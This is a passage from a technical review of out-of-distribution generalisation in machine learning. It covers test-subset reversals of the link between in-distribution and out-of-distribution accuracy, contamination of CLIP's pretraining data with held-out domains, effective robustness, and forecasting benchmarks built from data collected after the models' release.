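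| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often have stronger reversals. On 1,000 images from Terra Incognita the correlation was −0.77, and on 30,000 chest X-rays it was −0.99.

The results differ greatly between data sets. For chest X-rays and CivilComments, the reversal covers a large part of the test set and appears in both kinds of correlation. For PACS, it covers 250 sketches, and the rank correlation is still positive, so there is little sign of a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is also positive at Camelyon17's hospital 5 and is only −0.22 for the 1,000 images from Terra Incognita. A minority of unusual models may therefore account for much of the −0.77.

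Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, at 0.89 for 1,000 images from Terra Incognita, so the reversal doesn't come from taking fewer images. Using different families of architecture to find the subset and to test it weakened the reversal on chest X-rays but did not remove it. Choosing the test images least similar to the source images, as measured by a separate pretrained network, did not reveal the reversals. The subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would explain, although the search for each one was independent.

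A subset containing only images that are hard for every model would show nothing about spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked the images that the most models got wrong, and report that the correlation there was near zero and rarely negative. Two results make this control less reassuring. For many of the smaller subsets, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every image wrong and the accuracies didn't vary. Some larger subsets of hard images do show a reversal, with correlations of −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5.

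### What could cause a reversal

Testing on held-out models shows that the reversal isn't a quirk of the models used in the search. But the images are the same in both steps, and the search chose them because models with high ID accuracy do badly on them. Whether a subset selected in this way proves that a feature is spurious can be checked in the two-cue example, where we know everything about the cues. Take fresh images from the two source hospitals, so that there is no shift at all, and the same models as before, which follow colour on a fraction $c$ of images:

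| Cues | Share of images | Effect on accuracy of using colour more |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63.75% | None |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | None |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | Higher |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | Lower |

On the full set, ID accuracy and test accuracy rise together. Removing slightly more than 10% of the images, all from the group where only colour predicts the correct label, reverses this relationship. Images where relying on colour lowers accuracy then outnumber those where it raises accuracy, and the models with the highest ID accuracy have the lowest test accuracy on the remaining images. The correlation is strongly negative, even though the test images came from the training distribution.

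The same subset would exist even if colour were not spurious and matched the label 85% of the time at every hospital. Any imperfect cue is wrong on some images, and a search that uses the labels can collect them. A reversal therefore shows that the more accurate models rely on a feature that points to the wrong label on those images. That feature could be spurious, or it could be stable with some exceptions.

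The size of a subset can also be misleading. About three quarters of the images in this subset don't affect the correlation, because the two cues agree on them. The 55,000 chest X-rays may likewise include many that nearly all the models get right.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a task with two labels, a model that recognises the true class with probability $t$ is marked correct on mislabelled images with probability $1-t$, so better models score worse on them. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a subset made up mostly of mislabelled images can contain almost 20% of the test set. Testing on held-out models wouldn't expose this, because better models of every architecture would disagree with the same wrong labels. Most models would also get the mislabelled images wrong, so a reversal among the hardest images is to be expected. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) analyses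 another way that noisy data can break the usual pattern, using linear classifiers that have put weight on nuisance features, on which the true labels don't depend. If those features shift in the test data in a direction that works against the weights, and the classifier's margins are small, ID and OOD accuracy need not rise together.

The features the selected images share are therefore important evidence, though mixed. In the chest X-ray patient records, the category "Pleural Other" was more common in the selected subset than in the full test set (68% compared with 61%), and the presence of support devices, sex and race also differed significantly. The share of X-rays without any finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so label shift doesn't explain the result. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included animals partly hidden from view or photographed in infrared, while the excluded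 ones included animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. The model may have learned to depend on daylight, but dark pictures may also just be harder to classify. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used other models to describe the subsets, but found the descriptions inconsistent.

A more demanding test would describe the subset by a property observable without the labels, such as infrared capture, and then check for a reversal on new images with that property. If the reversal appeared there too, the selection could not be the cause. Changing only the suspected feature in each image would be better still.

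The subsets also provide a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on the cause. Choosing a share $\alpha$ of a test set is a reweighting with a density ratio of $1/\alpha$. A ratio of 1.3 is enough to reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy for the chest X-rays, compared with about 16 for PACS. Accuracy on the line is therefore a much more fragile basis for choosing an X-ray model than for choosing one that recognises sketches. However, as with any f-divergence ball, the calculation allows every image to have its own weight, and there may be no hospital with such a mix of patients.

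Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate, but reply that it can still harm the people for whom it fails. Their example is the association between occupation and gender, which is common enough to appear in both training and test data. A model that uses it would look accurate on such a benchmark but make systematic errors about women in mostly male occupations. This is a good reason to report accuracy on parts of a test set, however one defines "spurious". One version of the paper's abstract makes a broader claim about benchmarks, that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of aggregation. The conference version says that it "can be", which the evidence supports better.

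### Whether one test set predicts another

When a developer can't test on the target, success on another unfamiliar data set may not predict success there. In the two-cue example, it depends on which cue is less accurate on each data set. A model that switches from colour to shape gains 65 points at the third hospital but loses 15 at a hospital where colour matches the label 90% of the time.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned open models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from either the MNLI or SNLI data set. During training, they periodically measured accuracy on fresh data from the same source and on seven other test sets. Some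 of these were ordinary collections of sentence pairs, while others, such as HANS, were built to catch models that rely on superficial cues.

Accuracies on two test sets can rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted the accuracy on each OOD test set $d$ from the ID accuracy at the same point $t$ in training, and kept the difference:

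$$e^d_t=\mathrm{acc}^d_t-\hat g_d(\mathrm{acc}^{\mathrm{ID}}_t)$$

The difference $e^d_t$ is positive when the model does better on $d$ than the fitted curve $\hat g_d$ predicts from its ID accuracy. The correlation of these differences between two test sets is a partial correlation. If there were a general ability to handle unfamiliar data, separate from ID accuracy, the partial correlations would mostly be positive.

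The partial correlations between test sets had no consistent sign. The correlation for the same pair could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a clearer pattern. Accuracy also varied between test sets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, was 86.0% accurate on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

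Some of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT models of every size scored close to 50% on both PAWS and WNLI, and when a model is guessing, changes in its score during training reveal little about what it has learned. The experiments also covered only one task, with very small training sets and three training runs for each model. They give no support for treating a good score on one OOD test, such as HANS, as a sign that a model will do well on another, though they don't show that OOD results never carry over. Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several OOD test sets. In the two-cue example, more test sets would help only if at least one came from a hospital where colour is a worse guide than shape.

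## Out-of-distribution testing of pretrained models

A benchmark with a held-out domain is meaningful only if we know which domains the model was trained on. If a network starts from random parameters and trains only on slides from two hospitals, a third hospital's slides are out-of-distribution for it. Most current models instead start with pretraining on a broad collection of data, before developers adapt them to a task or use them as they are. This collection is often too large to inspect, and some developers don't disclose it, so it may already include the held-out domain. For example, a pretraining set of hundreds of millions of web images almost certainly includes many paintings, cartoons and sketches, which are styles that PACS holds out.

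In the two-cue example, suppose 20% of the pretraining slides come from hospitals with the third hospital's staining habit. Colour then matches the label on only 70% of the pool, so ERM follows shape and is right on 75% of the third hospital's slides instead of 10%. An evaluator who knew only about the first two hospitals would wrongly conclude that the model had performed well on an unseen reversal. The predictor is equally useful whether or not it saw the reversal in training, but its score is no evidence of how a model trained the same way would perform on a reversal missing from the data.

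### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual measure of robustness for pretrained image models. It gives the example of two models, one with 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, the other with 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Since in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually rise together, higher out-of-distribution accuracy need not mean greater robustness.

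They therefore fit a baseline $\beta$ to ordinary models, which predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

A technique can raise effective robustness $\rho$ while lowering OOD accuracy, if it lowers ID accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the technique causes. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

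"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to shifts between naturally collected data sets, even if they helped with artificial corruptions. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. The three highest effective robustness scores among accurate models were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. The model that scored 1.1 was trained on 300 million images, and a different network trained on the same images scored −0.2.

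The value of $\rho$ depends on the baseline models. Suppose the baseline models in the two-cue example all follow colour and differ only in how often they misread it. A model that misreads the colour of one image in seven is right on 75% of source images and 21% of the third hospital's. "Follow shape" has the same source accuracy but is right on 75% of the third hospital's images, so its effective robustness is 54 points. This figure would be the same whether the model had learned shape through an invariance penalty or from a corpus full of slides like the third hospital's.

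### What made CLIP robust

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pretrained model that achieved far larger gains. CLIP learns from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding), another does the same for each caption, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. To classify an image without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" for each class and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

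Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. They suggested that a zero-shot model can't exploit correlations found only in ImageNet because it hasn't been trained on it, but noted that the size and variety of the data or the use of language might also explain the result.

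Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

- **Size of the training set.** Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the data changes accuracy but not effective robustness.
- **Captions in training.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels. Both followed roughly the same line on most of the shifts.
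- **Wording of the class descriptions.** Over a hundred variations gave no more effective robustness than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses.
- **The contrastive loss.** Models pretrained on ImageNet with similar losses, but no text, had little or no effective robustness.
- **The training distribution.** Training on a different collection of images did change effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues tested whether learning from captions made CLIP robust, using about 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on them was 37.9% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Another model learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that a simple text search had found in about 11% of the captions. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse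 training data, and that captions helped mainly by making such data easy to collect.

Diverse training data might help a model recognise drawings because varied photographs teach it features that also work on drawings, or simply because the data contain drawings. Radford and colleagues checked for copies of the test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 data sets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a search for duplicates won't find sketches that aren't copies of test images, and these may be just as useful for learning to recognise sketches.

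### Removing a style from the corpus

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who removed near-duplicates of the test images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and found that CLIP still generalised well. The 2024 study found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. The researchers call the presence of such images in the training data domain contamination.

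This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers. They set these to be right about 98% of the time when assigning an image to either style, at the cost of discarding many suitable images. Out of about 200 million images, this left 57 million natural ones (mostly photographs) and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the standard test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images at a time:

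| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the natural-image model, which had seen no renditions in training, was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. The natural-image model scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets, but stray photographs in those sets had inflated its score.

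Adding renditions alone restored the accuracy, so their absence is enough to explain the fall, even though the filter also discarded ambiguous images such as collages. For photographs, the study also supports the other explanation, because the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness on new collections of photographs as models trained on all of LAION. Varied photographs therefore seem to prepare a model for unfamiliar photographs, but much less for drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result with larger corpora because the ratio was so stable, though they tested only one size of network and nothing beyond 57 million images.

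Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model for each domain they want to hold out. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead. They trained it so that a classifier couldn't distinguish its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images. Compared with a model trained only on the captioned images, accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.2% to 45.5%, and average accuracy on 33 other data sets fell from 49.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, so the procedure evidently damaged more than the model's knowledge of particular styles. It is therefore only a rough substitute for training a model without those styles.

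### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Domain generalisation methods usually begin with a pretrained network and fine-tune it on the source domains, so a good score could come from either stage. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* separates the two by comparing ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features as they were. These are the accuracies on unseen domains for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

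| Pretraining | Target | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With class labels | PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| With class labels | PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| With class labels | Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Without class labels (MoCo-v2) | Office-Home, average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

When the target resembles ImageNet, training the rest of the network on the source domains adds nothing. A method that only preserved the pretrained features could then appear to generalise better than one that learned more from the sources. The paper therefore recommends comparing methods on networks pretrained without class labels, or not pretrained at all. This would make the comparison fairer, but the results don't show that label-free pretraining removes the leak. The network has still been trained on ImageNet's photographs, and the last-layer score may have dropped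 because the features were less suited to a one-layer classifier.

A second recommendation is to test each trained model on several target domains. Researchers who use target labels to choose settings can tailor those settings to one target more easily than to three. In the paper's experiments, requiring the same settings for all three targets reduced the gain from using these labels by 35% to 79%.

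Practitioners use pretrained models because they work, so a test without one may say little about the systems they deploy. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep CLIP and divide the test images instead. For each image in five DomainBed data sets, they measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of its correct label, before any fine-tuning. This alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They then split the rest at 0.21:

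| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with averaged parameters | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

MIRO and CLIPood, which both keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, beat ERM by about ten points even on poorly aligned images, while fine-tuning with ERM was worse than not fine-tuning. Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that current methods exploit pretraining and learn few new general features from the source domains.

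Part of this drop follows from how they made the split. A low alignment score means CLIP already scored the image as a poor match for its correct label, and they set the threshold where accuracy began to improve. Many of the poorly aligned images are also inherently harder, for instance because the labelled object is small, and even the model trained on the target domain lost 15 points on them.

A fairer measure is the gap between CLIPood and that model, which is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Most of the gap comes from Terra Incognita, a data set of wildlife photographs, where CLIPood scores 19.9% on the poorly aligned images and the target-trained model scores 83.2%. Over the other four data sets, the gap averages 0.4 points for well-aligned images and 7.6 for poorly aligned ones. CLIPood is therefore weaker on poorly aligned images on average, but how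 much weaker varies widely by data set. It still classifies 87.2% of them correctly on PACS and 80.7% on VLCS.

Teterwak and colleagues call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", although they make no assumption about how the alignment arose. CLIP could match a picture to its label without having been trained on anything similar, or fail to match a kind of picture that was common in its training data. So the split can't show which domains the corpus contained, but it is useful for finding where fine-tuning fails.

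### Test data from after training

Another way to keep test data out of the corpus is to collect them after the model's release. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this for time-series models, which forecast a sequence of numbers from its past values. They compared 13 forecasters, six of them pretrained, on data from 1 January 2026 onwards, after all six had been released. The seven groups of series were daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views, plus weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates.

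Pretrained models did best in five of the seven groups. On electricity, an older statistical method called Theta ranked first, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, there was no statistically significant difference between any of the 13 methods, including a rule that repeats past values. The largest advantage was on weekly Wikipedia views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the irregularity of the series explained where pretraining helped.

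Wikipedia page views also make up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the model families, according to its developers. To test whether this mattered, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with another family, Chronos, on the same series, so that the difficulty of a series affected both. On average, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on Wikipedia series and 0.09 places better on other series. No model could have memorised page views from 2026, but a model trained on years of earlier page views has learned how they tend to behave.

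The effect is modest (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.13), and they describe it as an association, not a demonstrated mechanism. The effect also accounts for little of the pretrained models' advantage over classical methods. On daily page views, the best TimesFM model's error was 26% below that of the best classical method, and the best Chronos model's was 21% below. Either page views suit pretrained forecasters in general, or the Chronos data contained them too. Settling this would require a benchmark that sorts domains by whether each model's corpus includes them, but most developers describe their corpora too briefly for anyone to build one.

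### Widening the training distribution

One view is that domain contamination spoils an experiment but solves the practical problem, because the target is no longer out-of-distribution if the training data cover the domains people will meet. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses, for example, has no reason to mind if the model has seen similar slides before. The evidence above gives this view considerable support. Most of the specialised techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, whereas broader data gave CLIP a great deal. A domain also doesn't need to dominate the corpus. The random LAION sample contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, and the model trained on it did nearly as well on renditions as one whose training data contained 23%.

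This approach has the ordinary guarantee for ERM, a low average risk on fresh data from the training mixture. If the average risk is $\bar R$ and a domain makes up a share $s$ of the mixture, the risk on that domain can be as high as $\bar R/s$. An average error of 5% guarantees an error of at most 50% on a domain with a 10% share, and gives no guarantee on a domain with a 1% share. In the two-cue example, ERM switches from colour to shape only when slides with the third hospital's staining habit exceed about 13% of the pool. At 10%, colour still matches the label on 77.5% of the slides, and the model is wrong on 90% of the third hospital's slides even though its training data included similar ones.

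Coverage also can't fully resolve a conflict between domains if the images don't reveal which domain they come from. With a 20% share, ERM has a risk of 0.25 at the third hospital, although reversing colour there would give 0.10. If each scanner left a recognisable mark on its images, a flexible model could learn to reverse colour on images with the third hospital's mark. It would then be wrong on 90% of slides at a new hospital with the same scanner but the first hospital's staining.

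Radford and colleagues called it naive to assume that a large enough corpus would make all data "effectively in-distribution". Their counterexample was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. CLIP's training data contained almost no similar images, and the model's zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was 88%, below that of a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Developers could add handwritten digits to the next corpus, but only after noticing that they were missing.

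Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore argue that benchmarks should hold out whole domains as well as dates, and that developers should disclose enough about their corpora to make this possible. A hospital without that information can still label a few hundred of its own slides and measure the model's accuracy on them. It would then know whether the model works there now, but not whether it would still work after a change of scanner.
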